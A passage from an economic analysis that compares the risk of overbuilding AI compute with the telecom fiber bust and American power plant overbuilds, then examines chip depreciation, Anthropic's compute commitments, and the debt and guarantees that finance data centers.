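Traffic had already been doubling every year before prices collapsed, so the lower prices do not seem to have attracted much extra traffic in the short run. Similarly, when Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its crowded link to the United States in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third over the following days. McKinsey cites broadband as a case where new uses absorbed spare capacity, but this happened too late for many of the network owners.

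Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of running costs as capital spending, and its competitors had been trying to match those profits.

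Capital spending by publicly traded telecom companies fell to $49 billion in 2002, close to its 1995 level. Spending by the new local phone companies fell by nearly 80 percent in two years. According to Noam (2006), the industry worldwide had accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt, its shares lost $4 trillion in value, and it stabilized in 2004. Odlyzko, quoted by TaoSecurity, estimated spending on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

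The damage was concentrated in a few industries. *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (McCarthy, 2004) links the unsustainable surge in investment in 2000 to communications companies' overoptimistic profit expectations. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two thirds of the 2001 fall in American business spending on information technology. Outside telecom and the dot-coms, he finds it hard to identify much overspending. Productivity grew by more than 4 percent a year from the end of 2000 through 2003, compared with 1.4 percent between 1973 and 1995. So businesses that used the technology were benefiting from it while many of the companies that had built its networks were in bankruptcy, much as Perez's theory would predict.

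### Who bought the networks

Most of the failed networks kept running, often under new owners who had paid a small fraction of what the networks cost. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, controlled by Singapore's government, bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million in December 2003. That price valued all of Global Crossing at about $400 million, less than 2 percent of the $22.4 billion of assets it had listed when it went bankrupt. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for Tyco's undersea cables, which had cost more than $2 billion. The loss was even steeper at Iridium, which had put around $6 billion into its satellite phone network before private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to Caslon's *Boom profile*.

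WorldCom kept its network and shed most of its debt. It came out of bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, and Verizon bought it in early 2006 for about $8.5 billion.

Cheap undersea capacity helped Indian call centers and software companies serve American customers. YouTube, which opened in 2005, and Netflix streaming, which began in 2007, depended on moving huge amounts of data cheaply and on customers having fast connections at home. Long-distance fiber was plentiful by 2000, but the link from the local exchange to the house was still slow, and in 2004 Doms could not foresee when most people would have anything better than the cable and DSL service of the time. Much of the long-distance capacity could not be used until others upgraded those local links. AI agents may face a similar delay in offices that have not yet set up access for them.

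### Dark fiber and busy chips

Most fiber was unused in 2001, but AI chips are reported to be in use, and the newest ones rent for well above what their owners need to break even. The difference in use is partly due to cost. Adding a strand of fiber to a trench costs very little, but an extra chip costs as much as the first one, so few companies would buy chips just to keep them in reserve. Having 95 percent of AI chips idle would therefore be a far worse sign than having 95 percent of fiber unused.

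Heavy use today is a less reliable guide to demand over the next few years. In November 1998 the Swiss universities' link to the United States was so congested that it lost much of its data. Two years later the link's capacity was 39 times as large, but traffic had kept growing at close to its usual rate.

Better software lets existing chips run more agents, much as multiplexing let existing fiber carry more data. If capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, demand for agent-hours has to grow 4.6-fold a year to keep the same share of it busy. Comparing demand only with the number of chips would miss a good part of the new supply, as counting only miles of cable would have in 1999.

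Token sales on the OpenRouter AI marketplace doubled about every 71 days between February 2024 and October 2026, faster than the growth claimed for the Internet. But OpenRouter is no more representative of the AI industry than UUNet was of the Internet.

Traffic volume can also be a poor guide to revenue. In 2000, American cell phone networks carried about 1,500 terabytes a month and took in $49 billion over the year. Internet backbones carried at least 13 times as much traffic, but Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that Internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. WorldCom's revenue from business Internet connections rose 56 percent that year, while Internet traffic roughly doubled.

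AI looks stronger on this measure, since the labs' revenue has grown several-fold in a year. But that revenue is no larger relative to the spending than Internet revenue was. Telecom companies' capital spending in 2000 was about five times what Americans paid for Internet connections. Hyperscalers' data center spending in 2026 is nearly six times the annualized sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. In both cases, other lines of business help pay for the spending. The phone companies had some $300 billion of revenue in total, and the hyperscalers have advertising and ordinary cloud services.

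Fiber's long life was also of limited help to its owners. Odlyzko noted in 2001 that companies still sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a customer would need almost ten times as much capacity within about three years, and the old link would hardly be worth keeping alongside a new one ten times its size. He thought buyers should write off such a contract over three years. Chips also lose value as better and cheaper replacements arrive, and they wear out as well.

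Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that highly indebted newcomers built much of the fiber, whereas profitable companies with large cash flows are funding much of the AI investment. Amazon or Google could write off a bad year of data center investment and stay in business, but Global Crossing could not do the same with fiber. However, a company that can survive a mistake can also keep making it for longer, and not every data center builder is that rich. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, recommend judging each part of the industry separately, and consider speculative data center projects much more fragile than the largest public companies. The telecom bust also hit some businesses far harder than others. Of the five groups of telecom companies that Doms compares, the long-haul fiber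 builders increased their investment the most during the boom and cut it the most afterwards.

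## Power plants built ahead of demand

Large power plants can take a decade to build, so companies have to forecast demand further ahead than fiber builders did. In the 1970s, regulated American utilities ordered reactors they turned out not to need, and customers and taxpayers paid for most of the reactors the utilities abandoned. Around 2000, independent companies built too many gas plants, and their investors took most of the losses. Power companies are now planning for another large increase in demand, from AI data centers.

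### Forecasts that lagged behind demand

From 1960 to 1972, American electricity demand grew 7.1 percent a year, fast enough to double in about ten years. Most utilities forecast demand by extending this trend, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). They didn't account for economic growth or how customers would respond to prices. The oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel costs and slowed the economy. Electricity had been getting cheaper for 20 years, but from 1970 to 1982 its price rose about 4 percent a year faster than inflation. Demand grew only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982.

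Utilities lowered their forecasts almost every year, but the forecasts stayed too high until about 1980. The table's figures come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency.

| Forecast made in | Years covered | Northeast | Southeast | West | Range across nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1972–77 | 8.3% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 7.3–10.8% |
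| 1974 | 1975–80 | 5.5% | 8.7% | 6.6% | 5.5–8.7% |
| 1976 | 1977–86 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.9–7.3% |
| 1978 | 1979–88 | 3.4% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 3.3–6.0% |
| 1980 | 1981–90 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 1.5–4.4% |

These are yearly growth rates for peak summer demand, which a utility must have enough plants to meet.

Long lead times made the error much more expensive. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts that expected growth of 7.1 percent a year would plan to supply about 19,900 megawatts in ten years. If demand grew 2.6 percent a year instead, it would need only 12,900, or 35 percent less. If its plants took two years to build, the same error would leave demand only 8 percent below the forecast. Reactors could take a decade or more to license and build, so utilities had to commit to them with the least information about future demand.

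Generating capacity grew by almost 50 percent between 1973 and 1982. The reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21 percent to a high of 37 percent and was still about 33 percent in 1982.

The economist Paul Joskow points out in *Markets for Power in the United States* (2006) that surplus capacity pushes prices down in a competitive market but pushed them up under regulation, because regulators raised prices to cover the utilities' fixed costs. If a utility's plants cost $1 billion a year whether or not they run, and customers buy 20 billion kilowatt-hours, the utility has to charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the plants. If customers buy only 13 billion, it has to charge 7.7 cents. The higher price then gives customers another reason to use less.

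### One hundred canceled reactors

By the end of 1982, utilities had canceled 100 reactors after spending about $10 billion on them. The reactors had a combined capacity of 110 gigawatts, 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity utilities had ever ordered. The early cancellations cost little because the reactors were still only plans, but in 1982 utilities abandoned some that were up to 27 percent complete.

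Utilities cited lower demand forecasts as a reason for canceling about half of the reactors and a shortage of capital as a reason for canceling 44, and they often gave both reasons. The cost of building a reactor had also risen more than fivefold after inflation, compared with about threefold for a coal plant. Some utilities would therefore have canceled reactors even if their forecasts had been right. EIA also found that many of the canceled reactors could have saved customers money, because they would have replaced plants that burned expensive oil and gas.

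The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, planned five reactors. It canceled Units 4 and 5 in 1982. It also stopped work on Unit 1, which was 60 percent complete and had cost $2.1 billion. Public utilities have no shareholders to absorb a loss, so customers pay for canceled plants unless the utility defaults.

In the summer of 1983, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for Units 4 and 5. It was the largest municipal default in American history at the time. The bonds had looked safe because the utilities that were to receive the power had signed take-or-pay contracts. That June, the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign those contracts.

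### How regulators divided the cost

Private utilities needed permission from state regulators to charge customers for a canceled reactor. Regulators usually let them recover their spending in installments over about ten years, with no return on the unpaid balance. A utility that had spent $1 billion, for example, would get back $100 million a year. If its investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere, those payments would be worth only $614 million to them at the start, a loss of $386 million before taxes. Utilities could also deduct the loss from their taxable income, which passed part of the cost to taxpayers.

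EIA estimated how this would divide the cost of a typical canceled reactor.

| Years over which customers repay | Investors' share | Customers' share | Taxpayers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Some states were much harder or easier on investors. New York consistently let utilities recover everything from customers, including a return. Oregon let them recover nothing, because voters had passed a measure that barred charging customers for property not in service.

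In most cases, people who had no say in ordering a reactor paid for most of it, which probably made utilities less careful about their forecasts. The tax deduction also gave utilities a reason to abandon reactors that were further along in construction, since taxpayers shared the loss.

### The merchant gas boom

By the late 1990s, federal and state rule changes let independent companies build power plants and sell electricity at market prices, with no guaranteed return. These merchant generators mostly chose gas plants, which were cheap and quick to build, as EIA's *Most electric generating capacity additions in the last decade were natural gas-fired* (2011) explains. Many were combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam and generate more power.

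Joskow uses EIA data to show how much capacity companies added. He also reports how much a new plant built to meet peak demand would have earned, after operating costs, in the market run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region. Such a plant needed about $70,000 per megawatt each year to cover its fixed costs.

| Year | US capacity added (gigawatts) | Earnings of a new peaking plant in PJM, per megawatt |
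|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6.5 | |
| 1999 | 10.5 | $64,400 |
| 2000 | 23.5 | $18,900 |
| 2001 | 48 | $41,700 |
| 2002 | 55 | $25,600 |
| 2003 | 50 | $14,500 |
| 2004 | 20 | $10,500 |

More generating capacity opened from 2001 to 2003 than in any other three years in American history. Much of it opened after earnings had already fallen, because even a gas plant takes a few years to plan and build. The *State of the Markets Report* (2004), by the staff of FERC, the federal agency that oversees wholesale power markets, traces the plants that opened in 2002 and 2003 to decisions companies made when prices were high, from 1999 to 2001. Many power companies responded to the same high prices, much as British railway companies had each counted on the same passengers.

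Companies also built plants in places that did not need more power. Texas already had a reserve margin of 31 percent and New England 17 percent before companies added a lot more capacity. Many generators chose sites for their gas supply, tax breaks or ease of construction rather than for local demand. Parts of the country with weak transmission links, such as New York City, still needed new plants.

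Rising gas prices hurt the plants further. A gas plant earns the spark spread, which is the price of power minus the cost of the gas used to make it. An efficient plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour. Gas rose from $2 per million Btu in January 2002 to $6 a year later, so the plant's fuel cost rose from $14 to $42 per megawatt-hour. If power had stayed at $45, the spread would have shrunk from $31 to $3. Power prices did rise, but competition among so many new plants limited the increase.

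Combined-cycle plants were supposed to run 50 to 70 percent of the time. In 2003 they ran about 34 percent of the time, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011). At that rate, each megawatt-hour has to cover almost 1.8 times as much of the construction cost as it would at 60 percent.

Overbuilding explains only part of the poor earnings. Joskow argues that price caps and grid operators' actions kept prices too low even when power was scarce. His table supports this, since a new peaking plant would have fallen short of $70,000 even in 1999, before most of the new capacity opened.

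### Bankruptcy and recovery

NRG filed for bankruptcy in May 2003 and Mirant in July. Calpine, which had built one of the largest fleets of new gas plants, filed in December 2005. In 2003 several of their competitors were postponing debt payments to avoid bankruptcy, according to IJGlobal's *Mind the gap*. That August, Chaudhry and Wenner (2003), in *The “End Game” For Merchant Power*, reported that almost every region had more capacity than it needed and experts expected the surplus to last in many areas until as late as 2010 to 2014.

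Customers did much better than in the 1970s. Merchant companies owned about 85 percent of the gas capacity that opened between January 2002 and June 2003, so regulators could not simply add its cost to customers' bills. FERC concluded that investors bore most of the losses, while wholesale buyers got lower and steadier prices. In most regions with organized markets, average prices fell 8 to 15 percent in 2002, though cheap gas early in the year and mild weather also helped.

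Like the bankrupt railroads, the plants kept running. Creditors exchanged much of the debt they were owed for shares in the reorganized companies. As the new owners, they gained from running the plants whenever power sold for more than the fuel cost.

Shale drilling later lowered the price of gas, and grid operators used much of the spare capacity in place of coal plants. Average utilization of combined-cycle plants rose from 35 percent in 2005 to 56 percent in 2015, when it exceeded that of coal plants for the first time, according to EIA's *Average utilization for natural gas combined-cycle plants exceeded coal plants in 2015* (2016). The experts of 2003 had been roughly right about how long the plants would be underused, but electricity demand grew only modestly, and utilization recovered mainly because gas replaced coal generation.

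Plants from the boom were still useful twenty years later. EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023) reports that those that opened between 2000 and 2009 ran 55 percent of the time in 2022. An AI chip would not stay useful that long if customers were slow to arrive. Cheaper energy would not solve this problem, because electricity is only a small part of the chip's cost.

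### Power for forecast AI demand

American data centers' electricity use rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 (1.9 percent of the national total) to more than 200 in 2025 (4.8 percent). *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that grid operators and utilities in much of the country expect data centers to raise peak demand by 20 to 40 percent or more over the next decade. In 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecast that AI data centers and cryptocurrency mining would add 33 gigawatts of demand by 2031. The grid's record demand at the time was 91 gigawatts.

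Overestimating demand for agents could therefore lead to building too many power plants. In AI 2027, the world adds 60 million H100e in 2027. At the 550 watts each that Dean assumes, they would need 33 gigawatts. If weak demand for agents led companies to buy only half of those chips, the owners of plants built to power the other half would have to find other customers for 16.5 gigawatts.

Data center companies have good reason to ask for more power than they need. By Lee and Greenbaum's figures, a power shortage would idle about $130,000 of chips and buildings for every $10,000 or less saved on the power supply. Utilities have reason to avoid building too much, because idle power plants are a large part of their costs.

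Utilities also have to commit earlier, because new gas turbines now take five to seven years to arrive. A turbine ordered in 2026 may arrive after chips installed that year have reached the end of a five-year life, so the utility has to predict demand for chips that do not exist yet.

So far there are more signs of a shortage than of a surplus. In June 2025, developers planned to add 18.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle capacity by 2028 but had started building only 4.3, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025). By comparison, companies added 55 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds in 2002 alone. The PJM grid now covers 13 states and includes the large cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. PJM raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about half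 a gigawatt of new supply.

Electricity customers are already paying for demand that has not arrived. The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which it pays companies in advance to have capacity available. Its independent monitor attributed 40 percent of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

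### Why investors may hold back

Crosier and colleagues use figures for Texas to model how uncertain demand affects electricity prices. Data center demand starts at 8 gigawatts and grows by an average of 6 gigawatts a year. The sites open at random times and add 225 megawatts each on average, though a few add several gigawatts. Other demand starts at 55 gigawatts and grows 3 percent a year. Power plants also open at random times and add nearly 6 gigawatts a year on average.

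Across 1,000 simulations, the average price rises from $30 per megawatt-hour in 2025 to $33.43 in 2031. The standard deviation is $5.87, and in some simulations the price ends below $30. A new plant could therefore earn less per megawatt-hour in 2031 than existing plants earned in 2025, even if data center demand grows about as fast as ERCOT expects.

In the model, an investor who owns all the power plants then chooses how fast to build. A new plant sells more power but lowers the price that every existing plant receives. Under the model's demand formulas, 63 gigawatts sell at $30 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $1.89 million an hour. With one more gigawatt, the price falls by about 66 cents and revenue drops to about $1.88 million. Building is profitable only once demand has grown enough to make up for the lower price. In the simulations, the investor slows construction while data center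 demand is still rising.

This probably exaggerates the problem in competitive markets. A newcomer with no other plants would earn about $29,300 an hour from that extra gigawatt and would not care about the price other plants received. The merchant boom had many such newcomers, and they built too much. The model also excludes revenue after 2031, although a power plant lasts for decades, so building looks less worthwhile as that year approaches. Scarce turbines and slow grid connections may explain PJM's weak auction just as well.

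### Requests for power that nobody will use

Developers can ask several utilities to connect the same data center and then build wherever power is available first. If three utilities each receive a request for the same 500-megawatt data center, their combined forecasts could include 1,500 megawatts of new demand when only 500 will appear. Other requests come from speculators who have no tenant and hope to sell a site with a power connection.

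Data center plans can far exceed likely demand. In Texas, developers have announced roughly 100 gigawatts of data centers, three times the demand that the grid operator, ERCOT, forecast in 2025 for data centers and cryptocurrency miners by 2031. ERCOT already adjusts the figures it gets from local transmission companies before using them. A 2025 state law requires developers of large sites to disclose any similar requests for electric service elsewhere in Texas.

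AEP Ohio, which runs power lines in much of Ohio, had received requests for about 30 gigawatts of power. In July 2025, regulators ordered new data centers in its area to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts. The drop suggests that many of the requests were duplicates or speculative, though some may have been for real projects that moved to cheaper states.

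Those payments protect AEP Ohio's other customers from paying for unused power lines, but they don't protect the owners of power plants, which in Ohio are mostly independent companies. If the data centers never came, those companies' investors would bear much of the loss, as merchant investors did in 2002. In the Southeast, regulated utilities still own most of the plants, so regulators could again make customers pay for a large part of the loss.

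## Who loses when compute stands idle: chip lifetimes, contracts and debt

Regulators decided who paid for many unneeded power plants, but who pays for an idle AI data center depends on private contracts and on how long each part of the site stays useful.

### Chips, buildings and power connections

Lee and Greenbaum put the life of an AI chip at four to six years. Companies usually write off data center buildings over about 20 years, and power equipment often over 25 or more. For one of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the table spreads the costs of the chip, building and power equipment over these periods, assuming that the chip lasts five years.

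| Part | Cost | Life | Cost per year | Book value after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and its share of the server | $80,500 | 5 years | $16,100 | nothing |
| Share of the building | about $50,000 | 20 years | $2,500 | $37,500 |
| Share of the power supply | about $9,000 | 25 years | $360 | $7,200 |

The chip makes up 58 percent of the purchase price but 85 percent of the yearly cost. If the site stood empty for its first five years, its book value would still be about a third of the original.

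The power connection would probably hold its value best after a bust. New gas turbines take years to arrive, so a manufacturer or another data center operator might pay well for a site that already has electricity. The building is riskier. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. An owner could fill such a building with less demanding chips or pay to refit it. In a remote place with no other large user of electricity, the whole site could become a stranded asset.

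Wang and Chen warn that a data center's economic life may be shorter than the term of its financing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes Anthropic's 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky. If chips last five years, someone will have to fill that building with chips four times over the lease.

### Accounting life and useful life

Nobody knows in advance how long a chip will earn enough to be worth running. For its accounts, a company picks a number of years and deducts an equal part of the chip's price from its profit each year, a charge called depreciation. Suppose a $50,000 chip earns $18,000 a year after running costs.

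| Accounting life | Depreciation per year | Reported profit per year | Book value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $16,667 | $1,333 | nothing |
| 5 years | $10,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 years | $8,333 | $9,667 | $25,000 |

If the chip turns out to be worthless after three years, it will have brought in $54,000, and the owner will have made $4,000 whichever schedule the accountants used. But with the six-year schedule, the company will have reported $29,000 of profit and will have to write off $25,000 at once. The long schedule didn't cause the loss, though lenders and shareholders may have relied on the earlier profits.

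The choice of depreciation schedule greatly changes the industry's annual expense. Chips and servers account for roughly $440 billion of the $765 billion in AI capex that Lee and Greenbaum estimate for 2026. Depreciation on those chips and servers would be $147 billion a year over three years, $88 billion over five, or $73 billion over six.

### How long chips really last

In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thought the equipment would last two or three years.

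Lee and Greenbaum say many analysts share some of this concern because Nvidia now releases a much better design every year. But a chip too old to train the best models can still do less demanding work, such as generating training data. Lee and Greenbaum find that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100, released in 2020 and 2022, are high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more.

So far, rental prices support the longer depreciation schedules. Advertised rents for chips dating from 2020 to 2023 have risen since late 2024, and even older chips still rent for far more than their electricity costs. Burry's estimate of two or three years looks too short for the 2020 to 2023 chips.

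The shortage may account for much of those rents, as Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge. A GB300 can serve about 41 times as many coding agents as an H200. If a GB300 rents for $9 an hour, an H200 that had to match its price per agent would earn only 22 cents an hour, which might barely cover electricity, staff and repairs. Yet SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour for H200s. Some customers may run models that suit the older chip better, but much of the difference probably exists because new chips are hard to get. A glut would therefore shorten the useful lives of old chips just when their owners needed more time to recover the cost.

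Chip life also affects how much the industry must spend. To keep $2 trillion of chips in service, companies would have to buy $500 billion of replacements a year if chips lasted four years, but only $333 billion if they lasted six. Lee and Greenbaum conclude that plausible changes in replacement cycles can move total investment over several years by hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any other assumption they examine. Longer lives would help chip owners and reduce Nvidia's sales. They would also keep more old chips on the market during a glut.

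### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases as of its November 10 filing, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Annual payments therefore rise from about $71 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion from October 2027 through 2030. But Anthropic's customers can mostly cut their usage at short notice.

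Some of the contracts are take-or-pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to the largest cloud companies.

| Company | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3B | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0B | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only over a serious breach by Amazon |
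| Microsoft | $44.9B | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only over a breach or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These minimums average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. The exception for undelivered capacity could matter in a bust, because a customer with too much compute would have good reason to cancel late deliveries, and Microsoft would then have to find another customer. Microsoft has told investors that some of the chips it rents from others are already arriving late.

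Totals reported in October were much lower because Anthropic's first filing left the overall figure blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with deals to lease chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a different total. Rijo reports that Anthropic supplied its own total of $895.4 billion on November 2, including agreements signed since September. Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion eight days later. New deals probably explain only a small part of the difference between the October and November totals. The Google minimum, for example, grew by $6.8 billion between the first two filings.

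### A 30 percent shortfall

Suppose a lab plans for $100 billion of revenue and signs contracts for $70 billion of compute. Its other costs are $20 billion.

| | Plan | Revenue 30% lower, compute bill fixed | Revenue 30% lower, compute bill also 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100B | $70B | $70B |
| Compute | $70B | $70B | $49B |
| Other costs | $20B | $20B | $20B |
| Profit or loss | $10B | −$20B | $1B |

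The lab would still make a small profit if its compute bill were flexible, but if the bill were fixed, it would have to dismiss its entire staff to break even.

These figures are close to Anthropic's. Its compute bill for the next year is about $70 billion, and its other costs ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding non-cash charges for employees' donations. If its sales stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, it would lose about $13 billion over the year. A lab with contracts like these needs its sales to grow, so it can get into financial trouble even if it keeps all its customers.

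Anthropic could cover the losses from a bad year. By Sean's count, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and another $14.8 billion in unused credit. But if annual revenue stayed at $70 billion and non-compute costs were $20 billion, it would lose $20 billion in the first year. Rising compute bills would then increase the loss to about $67 billion a year, and the money would run out in about three years. Proceeds from the public offering would make it last longer.

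Anthropic has been more flexible than this suggests, because about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter came from expensive short-term deals. If revenue had been 30 percent lower and Anthropic had dropped all those deals, it would still have covered its costs, apart from the donation charges. Moving to cheaper long-term contracts raises its profit when revenue is strong but removes much of that protection.

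A lab with too much compute could also sublet some. If the lab in the table rented out a third of its capacity at half the price it pays, it would recover nearly $12 billion of its $20 billion loss. But in a glut, other labs would be trying to sublet too, so half price might be optimistic.

Finally, the lab could ask for easier terms. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, so they might prefer to accept lower or later payments than force it into bankruptcy. The cloud companies would then bear part of the loss even without a default.

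### From the lab to its landlords and lenders

A hyperscaler that loses a tenant still has the chips and can rent them out at the lower market price. Specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are less able to absorb losses because they borrow heavily to buy chips. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of debt. If its main customer leaves and the chips are worth only $5 billion, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. A company that had bought the same chips with its own cash would lose $5 billion but owe nothing.

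Lenders have started to worry about this. By October 2026, the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, and similar companies had fallen in price to increasingly stressed levels, according to *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026). In July, the credit rating agency S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so another downgrade would force some of them to sell their Oracle bonds.

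Other debt is owed by special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged one that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for about $31 billion of senior notes, which get paid first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, agreed to support the senior notes if the chips lose too much value, a guarantee that capefearadvisors puts at $29 billion.

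If Anthropic stopped paying and the vehicle could recover only $20 billion from the chips, the junior noteholders would lose their $4.5 billion and the senior noteholders would be short by $11 billion. The senior noteholders could claim most or all of that shortfall from Broadcom, depending on the terms. Broadcom would probably be selling fewer chips at the same time, so it would owe the most under its guarantee when it was least able to pay. The news site Forkast puts the total debt of this kind at $71 billion, apparently including a second deal of about $36 billion.

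Life insurers and pension funds buy a lot of highly rated long-term debt because they must make payments decades from now. They may regard the senior notes mainly as a loan to Broadcom. Pension savers are also exposed through shares because, as Wang and Chen point out, a few AI companies make up a large part of the index funds that hold many people's retirement savings. The companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, about 13 times what hyperscalers will borrow through bonds this year, though prices partly recovered. A fall in share prices makes savers poorer, but losses on debt can also bankrupt the borrowers and weaken the institutions that lent to them.

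### What central bankers and rating agencies found

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to another. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of the total from investment-grade companies. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chip makers and data center operators, is borrowing more than the British government. This borrowing may also be raising interest rates for governments and households, who would pay more even without a bust.

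The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. That total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, and is not an estimate of losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Google's future purchases and leases, at more than $1 trillion, would make up about a quarter of it if the Bank counts them the same way. Like the labs, then, hyperscalers have committed to purchases they may not need.

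Even these totals may be too low. The rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), warns that reported lease figures depend on companies' judgments about the future. For example, a company that leases a site for five years, with options to extend to twenty, reports only the years it is reasonably certain to use. If it has also promised to compensate the owner for leaving early, it may bear much more of the risk than the lease figure shows. Mark Habib, who covers digital infrastructure at S&P, told reporters it was "safe to assume" there was more debt the agency could not see, but he saw no need to change any ratings for now.

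The evidence so far suggests growing risk rather than a crisis. The Bank found that swings in AI share prices had done little damage to other markets and that the British financial system had been resilient. But lower-rated AI companies were paying more to borrow. The Bank also warned that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on AI shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

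S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) summarizes a study of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The agency expects all six to spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that revenue will grow faster and capex more slowly in 2028. If these changes came in 2030 instead, chips bought in 2026 would be four years old by then.

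### A bubble in some parts of the industry

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* asks whether investors are paying more for AI assets than future profits can justify. Wang and Chen propose five kinds of evidence. An analyst would first separate companies that earn money from AI or spend money on it from those that only talk about it, and then estimate each company's value from the cash it is expected to earn. The analyst would also test statistically whether the company's share price rises faster as it gets higher, a pattern typical of bubbles, and check whether news coverage and fundraising are growing faster than revenue.

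The fifth kind of evidence is whether the investment can pay for itself. Wang and Chen's condition, slightly simplified, is

R ≥ K / L + O + rK

where R is yearly AI revenue, K the money invested, L the useful life in years, O the yearly operating cost and r the return that investors require. Suppose a company invests $100 billion in chips, has operating costs of $5 billion a year and needs a 10 percent return. It needs $35 billion of revenue a year if the chips last five years and about $48 billion if they last three.

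Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics." They see the greatest risk in the valuations of private labs, software companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects. They find more support for the share prices of the largest infrastructure companies, which have high revenue and margins. But they explain how to run their tests and don't run them, so their conclusion is a judgment based on other people's evidence up to May 2026.

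The verdict seems right about where the weakest companies are, but it is less reassuring about how far their troubles could spread. When a hyperscaler guarantees a speculative project's debt, or Broadcom guarantees the notes that pay for its own chips, the stronger company takes on the weaker one's losses. Wang and Chen list circular financing as an open problem, and the Bank of England's report suggests it has become more important since they wrote.

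### Whether the largest companies can absorb the loss

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could survive very large write-downs. Their operations brought in at least $577 billion of cash in the twelve months to September, though they had only $62 billion of it left after capital spending.

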